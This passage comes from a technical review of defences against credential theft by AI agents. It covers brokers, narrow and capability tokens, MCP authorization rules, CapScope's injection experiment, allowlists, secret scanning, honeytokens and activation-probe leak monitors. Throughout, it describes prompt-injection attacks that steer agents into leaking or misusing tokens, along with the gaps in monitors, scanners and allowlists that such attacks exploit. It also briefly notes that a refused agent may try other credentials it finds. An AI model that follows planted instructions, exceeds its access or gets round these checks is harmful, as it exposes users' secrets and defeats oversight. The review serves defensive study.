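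One connection failed for a different reason. The broker put an API key in the request header, but the service, an economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, required it in the web address. The database rejected the request, and the key didn't leak to anyone else. Kenney and colleagues counted this as a configuration fault, separate from the 16 security checks. A broker has to send credentials in the way each service accepts them, and an operator who sets this up wrong may be tempted to give the agent the key directly.

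Sixteen checks on one company's product can't show how often brokers fail. Kenney and colleagues didn't test redirects, in which a service sends the client to another address, or what happens if an attacker controls an approved service. They also didn't try to inject instructions into an agent.

They also rated eight threats before and after adding a broker, multiplying likelihood by impact on scales from 1 to 5:

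| Threat | Without a broker | With a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Connection with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Badly configured connection | 9 | 6 |
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Credential found in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |

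These figures are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but their order makes sense. The largest reductions are for leaks that require the agent to have the secret. Excess permissions remain the largest risk because a broker doesn't change what a token allows. Prompt injection comes second because it can redirect the agent's legitimate requests. Its fall from 25 to 12 is the least certain figure because no experiment supports it. Kenney and colleagues suggest running an established injection test against an agent that uses a broker, which would replace this estimate with a measurement.

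### What an attacker gains from the broker

A broker that serves many agents holds many credentials in one place. In June 2024, the AI platform Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to the secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications, and advised them to replace their credentials. Attackers may not have copied every secret, but every customer whose secrets might have been exposed had to consider replacing them. Kenney and colleagues cite the incident as a reason for platforms like Hugging Face to make credentials easy to replace and revoke.

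Using a broker may also expose far more than credentials, because the broker has to decrypt each request to replace the placeholder, including any private documents the agent is sending. Pluto Security found that Anthropic's network proxy decrypts all the sandbox's encrypted web traffic. Companies therefore have to trust whoever runs the broker with this data, or run their own broker.

The programs a broker runs need protection too. Docker's broker can run a command on the developer's computer to fetch a credential. Docker tells developers to keep that command's program and settings out of any folder the sandbox can write to. Otherwise, an agent following planted text could change what runs on the computer outside the sandbox.

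Keeping credentials in one place also makes them easier to replace or remove. Anthropic rechecks its vaults periodically during a session, so a developer can do either without restarting the agent. But removing a token from the vault only stops the agents from using it. If someone has already copied the token, the developer also has to revoke it at the service that issued it, which Cline failed to do with its npm token.

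The broker can also become a confused deputy. In April 2026, *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* by the security blogger hi120ki described an example that doesn't involve prompt injection. Suppose Alice and Bob work for the same company and each stores a Notion token in a Managed Agents vault. Anyone with API access to the company's workspace could use any vault in it. Bob could therefore start a session with Alice's vault and have his agent read and change her Notion pages.

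Anthropic's interface warned users about this when they saved a credential. hi120ki recommends that companies give only administrators direct access to the vaults. Everyone else would use a separate program that checks who they are and selects their own vault. hi120ki has published such a program.

Identifying the user doesn't prevent misuse when planted text is steering that user's agent. If Bob's agent uses Bob's vault to share his private pages, the broker receives a request from the right person's session, for an approved service, with the right credential. It can refuse only if its rules or the token's permissions exclude the action. hi120ki found that vaults couldn't narrow those permissions. If a Slack token allowed both reading and posting, an agent could do both through the vault, so the developer had to request a narrower token from Slack.

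## Limiting what an authorised agent can do

Brokers and hardware-backed keys guard against stolen tokens, but they don't stop an agent from misusing its own access. Preventing that requires limiting which requests will succeed. If an agent's credential doesn't permit it to delete a repository, planted text can't make it delete one, even if the text fools the model completely.

### Narrower OAuth tokens

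OAuth scopes are usually labels, such as `files:read`, that a service defines in advance. They can separate reading from writing but are poorly suited to limits like "pay this supplier up to £200". Three later OAuth standards allow more precise limits.

Resource Indicators (RFC 8707) lets a client name the service where it intends to use a token when requesting it. The authorization server can then restrict the token's audience to that service. An agent that works with five services would have five tokens, and a malicious service that received one of them couldn't use it at the other four. But the standard doesn't limit what the agent does at the service the token was issued for.

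Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) lets the client send a structured description of the access it wants, such as the amount and recipient of a payment. The service still has to check each request against that description. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US standards agency, traces RFC 9396 to concern about static, coarse scopes.

Token Exchange (RFC 8693) lets a client trade a token for a narrower one. The new token can also name both the user and the agent. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) gives the example of a token recording that agent B is acting for agent A, which is acting for Alice. A service can use this record to give the agent fewer rights than Alice, or to find out later whether Alice or the agent made a request. If the agent uses Alice's own token, the service's logs show only Alice.

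Goswami notes that the standard leaves enforcement to each implementer. Like proof of possession, the record can't show whose instructions the agent was following.

### One coding task with two tokens

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in a private repository called `billing` and open a pull request, and the agent reads text planted by an attacker while working. The agent might have the developer's own token, which covers every repository and all their settings. Or the authorization server might have exchanged that token for one that lasts an hour and permits only reading `billing`, creating new branches there, and opening pull requests.

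| Attacker's aim | With the broad token | With the narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Make `billing` public | Succeeds | Fails, because the token doesn't cover settings |
| Read another private repository | Succeeds | Fails, because the token covers only `billing` |
| Create a long-lived API key | Succeeds, if the host allows it without a new login | Fails |
| Change the main branch directly | Succeeds | Fails, because the agent can write only to new branches |
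| Put a back door in the pull request | Succeeds | Succeeds, but the change has no effect until someone merges it |

The narrow token blocks the first four attacks even if nobody recognises them as attacks. The last one uses exactly the permissions the task requires, so the developer has to catch it when reviewing the code.

The comparison assumes that the agent can't reach the broad token. If the developer's usual command-line login is available in the same shell, planted text can lead the agent to use that login instead. The narrow token therefore has to be combined with a sandbox or broker that keeps the broad one out of the agent's reach. If a service doesn't offer tokens this narrow, a broker can apply similar limits itself, as CapSeal does.

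Limiting an agent's access also requires working out which permissions a task such as "fix the failing test" needs. In the draft standard *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) expect a planning step to turn the task into specific access needs before the agent requests authorization, but do not specify how it should do so.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

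Agents that use MCP may connect to tools from many companies, so it matters which services will accept a token. The July 2026 rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) require a client to name the intended MCP server in every token request, using the parameter from RFC 8707. The MCP server must reject any token that the authorization server didn't issue for it. Clients must send the parameter even to authorization servers that don't support it, but they may not get the restricted token they requested.

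MCP also forbids token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the client's token to another service. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server that calls another company's API to get a separate token for it. Suppose an agent uses an MCP server that looks up records in a sales database. With passthrough, the agent's token would have to work at the database too. The agent could then contact the database directly, avoiding any request limits or checks on the MCP server. Under the current rules, only the MCP server has a token for the database.

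The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends starting with low-risk scopes (permissions) and adding others when the client needs them. If a client with read access tries to change a file, the server refuses and lists the missing scope. The client can then ask the authorization server for a new token with that scope.

This approach can still give an agent more access than it needs. If the server doesn't specify which scopes a client needs at the start, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. This is safe only when the list is short, and the same document describes publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. The client is also supposed to include its earlier scopes whenever it requests more, so that it doesn't lose access it needs elsewhere. An agent that needed write access for one step may therefore keep it for the rest of the session,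 including when it later reads planted text. A developer can avoid this by using a separate, short-lived token for the step that writes.

Authorization is optional in MCP, and these rules cover only servers that use HTTP. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output should get their credentials from the environment instead. Many coding agents use local servers, so the ban on passthrough doesn't protect the API keys those servers hold.

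### Tokens that a holder can narrow

With Token Exchange, the client must contact the authorization server each time it needs a narrower token. A capability token can let the holder add restrictions without contacting anyone, while preventing the holder from removing any. This is useful when one agent gives part of its work to another.

Macaroons, which a team at Google introduced in 2014, do this with a keyed hash called an HMAC. Only someone with the key can calculate the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the key. The service starts with a secret key *k* and an identifier for the token. Each restriction then produces a new hash, with the previous hash as its key:

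*s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "only the `billing` repository")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "only until 10:00")

The finished token contains the identifier, both restrictions and *s*₂, but not *s*₀ or *s*₁. Its holder can add a "read only" restriction by using *s*₂ as the next key, but can't remove the time limit without *s*₁. When the token arrives with a request, the service recalculates the chain from *k*. It accepts the request only if the final hash matches and the request satisfies every restriction.

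Software outside the agent should add the restrictions to a macaroon and give the agent only the restricted version. If the agent receives the broad macaroon and narrows it before use, planted text can lead it to use the broad one instead. A macaroon is also a bearer token unless one of its restrictions requires proof of possession.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes capability tokens that use signatures in place of a shared secret. Each token names the agent that may use it, the service, the limits and an expiry date. The agent can prove its identity with its own key, so a copied token is of little use. When one agent delegates work to another, it signs a new token linked to its own, and the service checks that each token in the chain only narrows the permissions of the one before.

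In one example, a user gives a travel agent called Atlas a budget of $5,000 for a trip to Paris. Atlas lets a flight agent reserve seats, with a limit of $1,500, but not pay for them. After the user approves the whole itinerary, Atlas cancels the reservation tokens and issues new ones that permit payment of specific amounts. If planted text reached the flight agent during the reservation stage, the agent might reserve a bad flight, but it couldn't buy one or book hotels.

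A service can easily check that $1,500 is within a $5,000 limit. Other limits are harder to compare, and Subramanian and Sengupta accept that each field would need its own rules. For example, a token could state that its purpose is a family holiday, but an airline can't readily check whether a particular flight fits that purpose.

Subramanian and Sengupta also discuss how to cancel a token quickly. The service can check every earlier token in the chain online, but the delay grows with the length of the chain. Another option is to issue tokens that last about five minutes. They think an online check is usually worth the delay. Their paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

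### Agentic JWT

Goswami argues that scopes are the wrong unit of permission for agents. He compares a scope to permission to enter a building, and an intent to permission to do one task inside it, such as attending a meeting in a certain room. An Agentic JWT therefore ties a request to a particular user intent and, optionally, to one step of a workflow that the authorization server has approved.

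The agent's token identifies it by a hash of its prompt, tools and configuration. A small library in each agent's process calculates this hash, obtains the token and signs requests with a key unique to that agent. If several agents share one program, a low-privilege agent shouldn't be able to use a higher-privilege agent's token. A service can refuse a request that doesn't belong to the current step.

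Goswami built a prototype in Python and reports that it blocked every attack request he tried, including replays, impersonation and prompt injection, with less than a millisecond of overhead. He left the full security and performance evaluation for a later paper, so these tests show that the checks work but not how well they would hold up against an adaptive attacker.

The design has two weaknesses for coding agents. Text that an agent reads in a file doesn't change its original prompt, tools or configuration, so the hash may stay the same after an injection. The workflow check would then have to stop the attack, but it is hard to approve a detailed workflow in advance when the agent doesn't yet know what is causing a bug. The library also runs inside the agent's process, so an agent with an unrestricted shell may be able to interfere with it, although Goswami treats it as tamper-proof.

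### Setting permissions before reading untrusted text

If a system sets an agent's permissions after the agent has read planted text, the text can influence those permissions. CaMeL, a 2025 design, avoids this with two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts information from untrusted documents but can't call tools. A separate interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

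Suppose a user asks such a system to email the total of an invoice to their accountant. The first model writes a program that finds the invoice, asks the second model for the total and sends the result to the accountant's address in the user's contacts. Planted text in the invoice might produce a false total, but it can't add a recipient, because the program was written before the second model read the invoice. If the program had to take the address from the invoice, the interpreter could block the email or ask the user first.

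*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes several related systems. Fides labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and tracks the labels as the data moves. Progent checks tool calls against rules that a language model writes for the task. The model can tighten the rules during the task, but loosening them requires approval. PACT checks where the important details of a tool call, such as the recipient of a message, came from.

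CaMeL was tested on web and email agents. Programming is harder to plan in advance because the agent often has to run the tests before it can tell which file to change. Bouras and colleagues therefore designed CapScope for coding agents. It sets limits on files and commands at the start, then lets the agent choose its steps within them.

### CapScope's experiment

CapScope first makes a separate call to a language model, which sees the user's request and the project's file names but not the files' contents. The model predicts which files the task will need to read or change and which commands it will need to run. Ordinary software checks this prediction and sets it as the upper limit on permissions for the session. When the main agent delegates work to another agent, that agent gets only some of these permissions. CapScope checks every tool call before it runs.

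For example, one agent might run the tests while another edits the source code. If an attacker plants an instruction in the test output to replace the project's signing key, and the first agent tries to follow it, CapScope blocks the edit because that agent isn't allowed to edit source files. A single policy for the whole task would allow the edit, since fixing the bug requires changing source files.

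The experiment used five small Python projects, each with one bug. Bouras and colleagues planted instructions in five kinds of places: the README, an instruction file for agents called AGENTS.md, a skill file, a comment in the code and the output of the tests. The instructions led the agent to run a project script or write to a project file, which might be normal in other tasks but wasn't needed for this one. The researchers compared four sets of permissions, running each combination three times with the model qwen3.5-flash, for 300 runs in all:

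| Permissions | Injected action took place | Bug fixed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 runs | 145 seconds |
| One fixed policy for all tasks | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The fixed policy blocked well-known dangerous actions, such as reading SSH keys or deleting many files, but it made almost no difference because the injected actions looked like ordinary project work. Tailoring the policy to the task helped somewhat, and giving each agent its own permissions helped much more.

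CapScope didn't make the model better at recognising attacks. The model still attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but only three attempts succeeded. All three came through AGENTS.md, where the success rate was 3 in 15. Bouras and colleagues say an attack can still succeed if an agent receives broader permissions than its work requires, or if planted text influences how the main agent describes a subtask and therefore which permissions it grants. In both cases, the action has to fall within the limit set at the start.

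Agents caused part of the delay by repeating requests that CapScope had refused. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit, which raised the average, and the median was 208 seconds. Of the seven failed runs, two failed because the initial prediction left out a necessary permission. In two others, an agent without permission to edit the code found the right fix, but the fix never reached the agent that could. The last three had fixed the bug but ran out of time.

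The results are good evidence for separating permissions between agents, but the test covered only one model and short repairs. It didn't include large changes across a project, where a prediction based on file names would be more likely to leave something out. None of the attacks involved stealing or using a token.

CapScope also needs a sandbox, because it doesn't check what test code does once an agent has permission to run it. Its read limits apply only to the agent's file-reading tool, so the agent can still use permitted search commands to look at files outside those limits.

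### Separating proposals from execution

The read-only agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows can only propose changes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes what happens to a proposal:

1. When the agent wants to post a comment or open a pull request, it calls a tool that records the proposal in a file.
2. The agent finishes, and GitHub passes the file to a separate job.
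3. The second job checks that the project's owner has allowed this type of action and that the agent hasn't exceeded the permitted number.
4. The job removes suspicious web addresses and anything that looks like a credential.
5. If the proposal passes, the job carries it out with a token that has only the permissions for that type of action.

The checks also limit where the agent can act. By default, it can comment only on the issue that started the workflow, unless the owner allows others. If planted text told an issue agent to post spam across a project, this default and a limit of one comment per run would restrict it to one unwanted comment on one issue. Owners can also use a preview mode, which shows what the agent would have done without changing anything.

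The specification also addresses cache poisoning, which let an attacker move between workflows in Clinejection. Agentic Workflows keeps separate branches of its cache memory for different trust levels, so a run started by an unknown outsider can't write data that a more trusted run will later use.

GitHub accepts that an agent that stays within all the limits may still produce something inappropriate that looks legitimate. The specification reports no attack tests, so it describes how the product should work but not how often its checks fail. The method is easier to apply to comments and pull requests than to a task where each step depends on the result of the last. For example, an agent repairing a live server needs to know whether its first change helped before it can finish the work.

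Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, propose checking actions one at a time. The agent has to state what each action will do, including its target, size and destination, but a persuasive explanation can't gain it extra permission. A server compares the statement with the actual request and with its own record of what the user wanted. The server refuses the request if it finds a contradiction, and refers it to a person if information is missing.

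The researchers wrote 136 test scenarios, and the system gave the specified result in all of them. This mainly confirms that the software follows its rules. In a test based on AgentDojo, a set of simulated attacks on agents, existing controls already stopped all 12 harmful requests from running automatically. The new check refused them outright, so a person would not have to review them.

### What makes a human approval count

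An approval is useful only if the person sees what will happen. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance requires programs that install a local MCP server with one click to display the full command, warn that it could be dangerous and wait for explicit approval. The program must not shorten the command, since an attacker could put the harmful part at the end.

Even the full command may not tell a user enough. A command to install a package doesn't show what the package's install script will do, which was also a problem in Clinejection. For an action at a service, showing the effect is more helpful, such as "make the private repository `billing` visible to everyone". The description should come from software that reads the actual request, not from the agent.

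The approval also has to apply to that action alone. Suppose a developer approves merging a pull request, and the agent then adds another change to it. If the approval names only the pull request, the merge will include code that the developer never saw. An approval that names the exact version of the code would become invalid once the agent made the change. The approval should also expire soon and work only once.

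Circumstances can change in other ways between approval and action. Zhu and Wang therefore require the server to reload the current facts and repeat all its checks before it carries out an approved request. They tested only creating requests for review, not this later step.

NIST argues that an agent that asks for approval too often trains its user to click "allow" without thinking. It compares this to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker who has someone's password sends login prompts to their phone until they approve one. The comparison is reasonable, but NIST gives no measurements of people supervising agents, so it is unclear how quickly their attention declines or how many prompts are too many.

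In CapScope's logs, the model attempted the injected action in 34 runs, and in 27 of those it tried more than once. If each attempt had produced an approval prompt, the user would have had to refuse the same attack repeatedly. Someone who correctly refuses 95% of harmful prompts has a 23% chance of approving at least one out of five, if the decisions are independent. The software should therefore remember a refusal and block similar requests automatically. Bouras and colleagues switched approvals off in their experiment, so they couldn't test how people would respond.

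Another way to reduce approval prompts is to have the user approve a plan, which NIST calls a "flight plan", and ask again only when the agent departs from it. This works best when the plan contains limits that software can enforce, like the permissions in CapScope. If the plan is only prose, software can't reliably tell whether the agent has departed from it.

NIST also warns about requests from a server to the user. MCP lets a server ask for more information during a task, and an attacker could use this to ask for a password. Under MCP's rules, servers should not request sensitive information this way.

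### Standards for agent authorization

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has no finished standard for authorising AI agents. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, has made the most visible progress. It combines existing standards instead of defining a new protocol. It requires that the language model have no access to credentials, and it describes fixed API keys as unsuitable for identifying agents. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, and by September 2026 a version under the group's name had replaced the original. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the draft, which may still change considerably.

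Other proposals are drafts by individuals. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed naming the agent when asking a user for authorization, but the draft expired in February 2026. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) combines user consent with tokens that are tied to a key and narrowed through Token Exchange. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) would add the agent's task and any required human oversight to its token. Subramanian and Sengupta based their design partly on this draft. Anyone can submit such a draft, so products from different companies may not support the same one.

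NIST is also at an early stage with agents. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, in February 2026. Its questions are basic, such as whether an agent's identity should last beyond a single task. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The centre has released a summary of them and is still inviting comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* continued NIST's series of articles on the subject in October 2026.

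NIST's work on tokens in general is further along. In September, it finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026). Organisations can therefore already use narrow, short-lived tokens, but they have to decide for themselves how to match them to an agent's task.

### Whether useful work needs broad authority

A common objection to narrow permissions is that they make agents much less useful. People use agents for open-ended work, where nobody can say at the start which permissions the agent will need. If the agent has to stop and ask for each new permission, the user may grant them all at once to avoid the interruptions.

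CapScope's results weaken this objection for small tasks. The agents fixed nearly as many bugs as they did without restrictions, and the main drawback was that they took longer. The objection is stronger for bigger tasks, since a migration that affects hundreds of files may well need broad write access, but there is less evidence either way.

Even a large task rarely needs all its permissions at once, or in the same agent. One agent can investigate a problem with broad read access, and another can then make the changes with access to only the relevant files. Some permissions aren't needed at all: a migration may involve every file in a repository without needing to make the repository public, create an API key or change who has access. Withholding permissions for rare, serious actions like these barely limits the agent's work and prevents much of the worst damage.

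### Data that leaves through permitted actions

It is harder to stop an agent from leaking data through actions it is allowed to take. Suppose an agent can read private customer reports and reply to public bug reports. Each permission is reasonable, but planted text could lead the agent to copy a customer's details into a public reply. The token allows both requests, and so would CapScope, whose designers say it doesn't keep data confidential.

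An agent with only read permissions may still be able to send information to someone else. When it opens a web page, it sends the page's address to the site, and an attacker can have the agent put private data in that address. Search terms can carry data out too.

Splitting the work between two agents doesn't solve the problem if they can exchange text freely. The agent that reads the customer reports could pass private details to the one that writes public replies without marking them as private. With labels like those in Fides, the software can block any public reply containing information derived from a private report.

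Labels can block harmless actions. Once an agent has read one private document, cautious software may have to treat everything the agent writes afterwards as private, because a language model can rephrase a secret so that no filter will recognise it. The agent then can't answer a public bug report without approval, even if its answer contains nothing confidential. CaMeL reduces this problem by tracking individual values through a program, but a coding agent usually works with all its material in one conversation.

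GitHub plans to add rules based on whether a repository is public or private. Until such controls are common, the simplest precaution is to keep private data and public outputs in separate sessions. An agent that answers public bug reports can work with a token that covers only public repositories. If it needs a fact from a private report, a person can look it up and decide whether to share it.

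## Blocking, detecting and recovering from token leaks

Narrow permissions and separate sessions leave an agent with less to leak, but some tokens will still get out. The owner also has to try to block any outgoing request that contains a token and, if that fails, notice the leak and cancel the token before an attacker does much with it.

### Lists of permitted destinations

An allowlist names the network addresses that an agent may contact, and a firewall or proxy blocks all others. If planted text leads an agent to send a token to the attacker's own server, the request fails even if the model doesn't detect the attack.

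GitHub's Copilot agent runs behind a firewall by default. The standard allowlist covers GitHub, package registries and other common sources of software. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so a reviewer may learn about a failed attack. According to GitHub, the firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its shell tool. It doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps a project's owner has configured, and sophisticated attacks may get around it.

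Claude Code's sandbox sends its traffic through a proxy that checks the requested hostname. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that this proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't inspect what the agent sends, and code in the sandbox may be able to disguise its real destination. Companies that want stronger protection can use their own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic, as many credential brokers already do.

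Allowlists are weakest when a permitted service accepts content from its users, as code hosts do. Anthropic and Docker both warn about this, using github.com as the example. Since the Cowork flaw, Anthropic has thought of each allowlist entry as granting access to every function the domain offers. Narrower entries help. Copilot's list, for instance, can limit access to one path on a host.

*Names Are Not Objects* (2026), which describes a system for confining coding agents, reports two attacks that still succeeded. The agent was allowed both to read a secret and to post to an outside address, and it could encode the secret in what it posted because a rule about destinations doesn't restrict content.

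*Environment Steering* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of tasks that name a recipient. If a user asks an agent to email a report to their accountant, software can refuse to send it to anyone else, so private data can't reach an attacker whatever the email contains. The paper advises against also searching the content, because that would block legitimate messages that happen to include a protected value. This is a good argument for emails and payments, where the address identifies one person or account, but a much weaker one for a code host, where millions of accounts share one address.

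### Secret scanning

A secret scanner searches text for strings that look like credentials. Many services make this easier by starting their keys with a recognisable prefix. Since August 2025, GitHub's remote MCP server has scanned whatever agents send to its tools in public repositories. It blocks any call that contains a secret unless the user chooses to proceed. GitHub (2025) gives prompt injection as a reason for the check. Agents can also use the server to scan code before they commit it, which became generally available in May 2026 (GitHub, 2026).

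Agents leak secrets in code even when no one is attacking them. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* found a secret in 3.2% of the public commits (saved code changes) that Claude Code helped to write in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. GitGuardian sells scanning tools, so it has a commercial interest in these figures. Claude Code's rate fell from a peak of 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August to 13 in December, by which time the difference had disappeared. GitGuardian says Claude Code's commits were about twice as long as other commits for much of the year, which may explain part of the earlier gap.

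Scanners raise many false alarms. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about 10 million websites for credentials to 14 services. It found roughly 2 million candidates, of which 1,748 worked in harmless test requests. About 98% of the candidates came from the pattern for GitHub tokens, which also matches many ordinary identifiers. Telegram's token format is more distinctive, and 85% of the Telegram candidates were real.

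Testing each candidate removes the false alarms, but a scanner can't test credentials for every service. GitGuardian estimates that teams that act only on confirmed secrets miss 46% of the critical ones.

Scanners also miss altered secrets. GitHub Agentic Workflows searches a run's files for the exact value of each known secret and masks it before uploading the files, so it would not mask an encoded copy. According to GitHub, a second AI agent then reviews the proposed output for leaks and can stop the workflow. This agent may recognise a leak that an exact search misses, but it reads text that the first agent wrote, and an attacker may be able to plant instructions for it there.

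A scanner on a public site is useful for leaks like those in Comment and Control, where the agents revealed credentials on GitHub itself, but it can't find a token that a thief has copied privately. When GitHub finds a partner company's credential in a public repository or npm package, it alerts that company, which decides whether to revoke it (GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*). GitLab, another code host, can revoke its own users' leaked access tokens immediately (GitLab's *Automatic response to leaked secrets*).

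### Honeytokens

A honeytoken is a decoy credential that no legitimate program needs. The owner leaves it where a thief would look, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. *PHANTOM* (2026) points out that the alarm works even if nobody noticed the theft, and that the attempt can reveal which computers the thief is using.

A thief who recognises a decoy credential will leave it alone. Decoys made from a template are easier to recognise because they tend to have generic names and settings, while those of real credentials reflect the company that uses them.

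Anthropic has used a similar method to watch its own agents. Employees were discussing a working injection prompt in Slack when someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The employees added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

Honeytokens do little to stop an agent from misusing a tool the developer has already logged in to, because the agent never needs to use the decoy credential. They can also raise an alarm when there is no attacker, since an agent that is refused access may try any other credential it finds, though the owner would probably want to know about that too.

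### Chauhan and Revankar's three monitors

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) combines honeytokens with two other ways of detecting leaks. The prototype is for agents whose prompts contain both credentials and untrusted text, which means the model could repeat a credential in its answer.

#### Reading activations before output

Activations are the numbers that a language model calculates internally as it processes text. The first monitor, an activation probe, examines them before the model produces any output:

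1. It takes activations from the last quarter of the model's layers, at the end of the prompt. The model processes text from left to right, so activations at the credential itself can't reflect a request that comes later.
2. For each layer, it measures how far the activations are from their usual values on 500 harmless prompts.
3. A small neural network combines these distances and decides whether the model is probably about to reveal a credential.

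The distance for one layer is

*d* = √( Σ (*z*ⱼ − *μ*ⱼ)² / (*σ*ⱼ² + 0.001) ),

where *z*ⱼ is an activation, and *μ*ⱼ and *σ*ⱼ² are its mean and variance on the harmless prompts. An unusual value therefore counts for more if that activation normally varies little.

Chauhan and Revankar used four open-weight models: Qwen-2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. With the larger Qwen model, the probe scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt 99.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the best method that used only the output text. The probe also kept working when the attacker asked for the credential in an encoded form, which made several of the text-based methods less accurate.

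They then tested the whole prototype on attacks from four public collections, using examples that they had not used to train the probe. They measured false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts:

| System | Attacks detected | False alarms | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for decoys in the output | 30% | 0% | 2 ms |
| Output filter | 55% | 8% | 50 ms |
| Input filter | 60% | 15% | 120 ms |
| Prototype without the activation probe | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
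| Activation probe alone | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

The probe did worse here than in the first test, where it caught at least 98% of attacks. That figure follows from its F1 score of 0.990, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. The probe's accuracy evidently depends on the attacks used. Even a 1.8% false-alarm rate could be a nuisance, since an agent that handles 500 harmless prompts a day would set off about nine false alarms.

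#### Calibrated decoys

To make realistic honeytokens, Chauhan and Revankar counted how often each character follows another in real credentials of a given format. They added random noise to the counts to limit how much the decoys could reveal about any one real credential. They also set the alarm threshold from a sample of harmless outputs instead of by hand. This threshold is reliable only if later outputs resemble the sample.

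Suppose the model can see *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, and the attacker picks one at random. If the detector misses a leaked decoy with probability *β*, the chance of catching the attacker is

*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*).

With one real credential, four decoys and a 1% miss rate, this is about 79%. It could fall to zero if the attacker can tell which credential a tool uses. If a broker keeps all the real credentials outside the sandbox, the developer could leave only decoys inside it, so that *m* is zero and the attacker can only pick a decoy.

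The decoy detector made no mistakes on a small set of scenarios, but it caught only 30% of the public attacks by itself.

#### A running count of leakage

An attacker can also extract a credential a little at a time, so that each answer looks harmless. The third monitor estimates how much each answer reveals and adds up the estimates over the conversation. A trained model compares the answer with the real secret and 16 alternatives, and gives the real one a probability *p* of being the match. The score for that turn, in bits, is

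log₂(17*p*).

An answer that reveals nothing should give *p* = 1/17 and a score of zero. If the answer clearly points to the real secret, *p* is close to 1 and the score is about 4.09, the maximum. The monitor blocks an answer once the total score reaches 10 bits, which takes at least three turns. It can't catch a credential that leaks all at once, so the other two monitors are needed for that.

Chauhan and Revankar tested this on 50 synthetic conversations that they wrote themselves. Each had 20 turns, including four to eight attempts to extract part of a secret. The running count detected 90% of the attacks, at about the ninth turn, and blocked no harmless answers. LlamaGuard, a safety model that judged each turn separately, detected 12%, and a honeytoken detector caught 6%.

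The 90% figure comes from only 50 conversations, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 79% to 96%. Real attackers may also behave quite differently from the synthetic ones. The monitor missed conversations where the attacker acted early and stopped before the total reached the limit. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation, unless the system keeps it between sessions.

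#### What the prototype can't monitor

The prototype doesn't check credentials that an agent passes to a tool in structured arguments. Chauhan and Revankar call this a severe blind spot and suggest running the same checks on each tool call before the agent sends it. The gap matters more for coding agents than for chatbots because coding agents do most of their work through tools.

The probe also needs access to the model's activations, which the developers of Claude and GPT have but people who use these models through an API don't. Chauhan and Revankar didn't test whether a probe trained on one model works on another, and they describe all their results as preliminary. None of the monitors would detect an agent that misuses a token without revealing it.

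### Logs that separate the agent from the user

If a token names both the user and the agent, as Token Exchange allows, a service's log can show which of them made a request. But as Anthropic points out, after a successful injection the log shows only an authorised API call. To explain why the agent made that call, investigators also need a record of what it read and did beforehand. GitHub Agentic Workflows saves the prompt, the agent's output, its proposed code changes and its network requests for each run. An investigator could use these records to trace a suspicious comment to the issue where someone planted the instructions.

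The agent shouldn't be able to edit its own logs, because planted text could lead it to delete the evidence. The logs also need scanning for secrets, since they may include any credential the agent has read.

Isolating an agent can make it harder to monitor. Companies that evaluated Claude Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the agent's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

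### Revoking and replacing tokens

A revoked access token may keep working until it expires if it is self-contained, meaning it includes its own permissions and expiry time, signed by the authorization server. An API can accept such a token without asking whether the server has revoked it.

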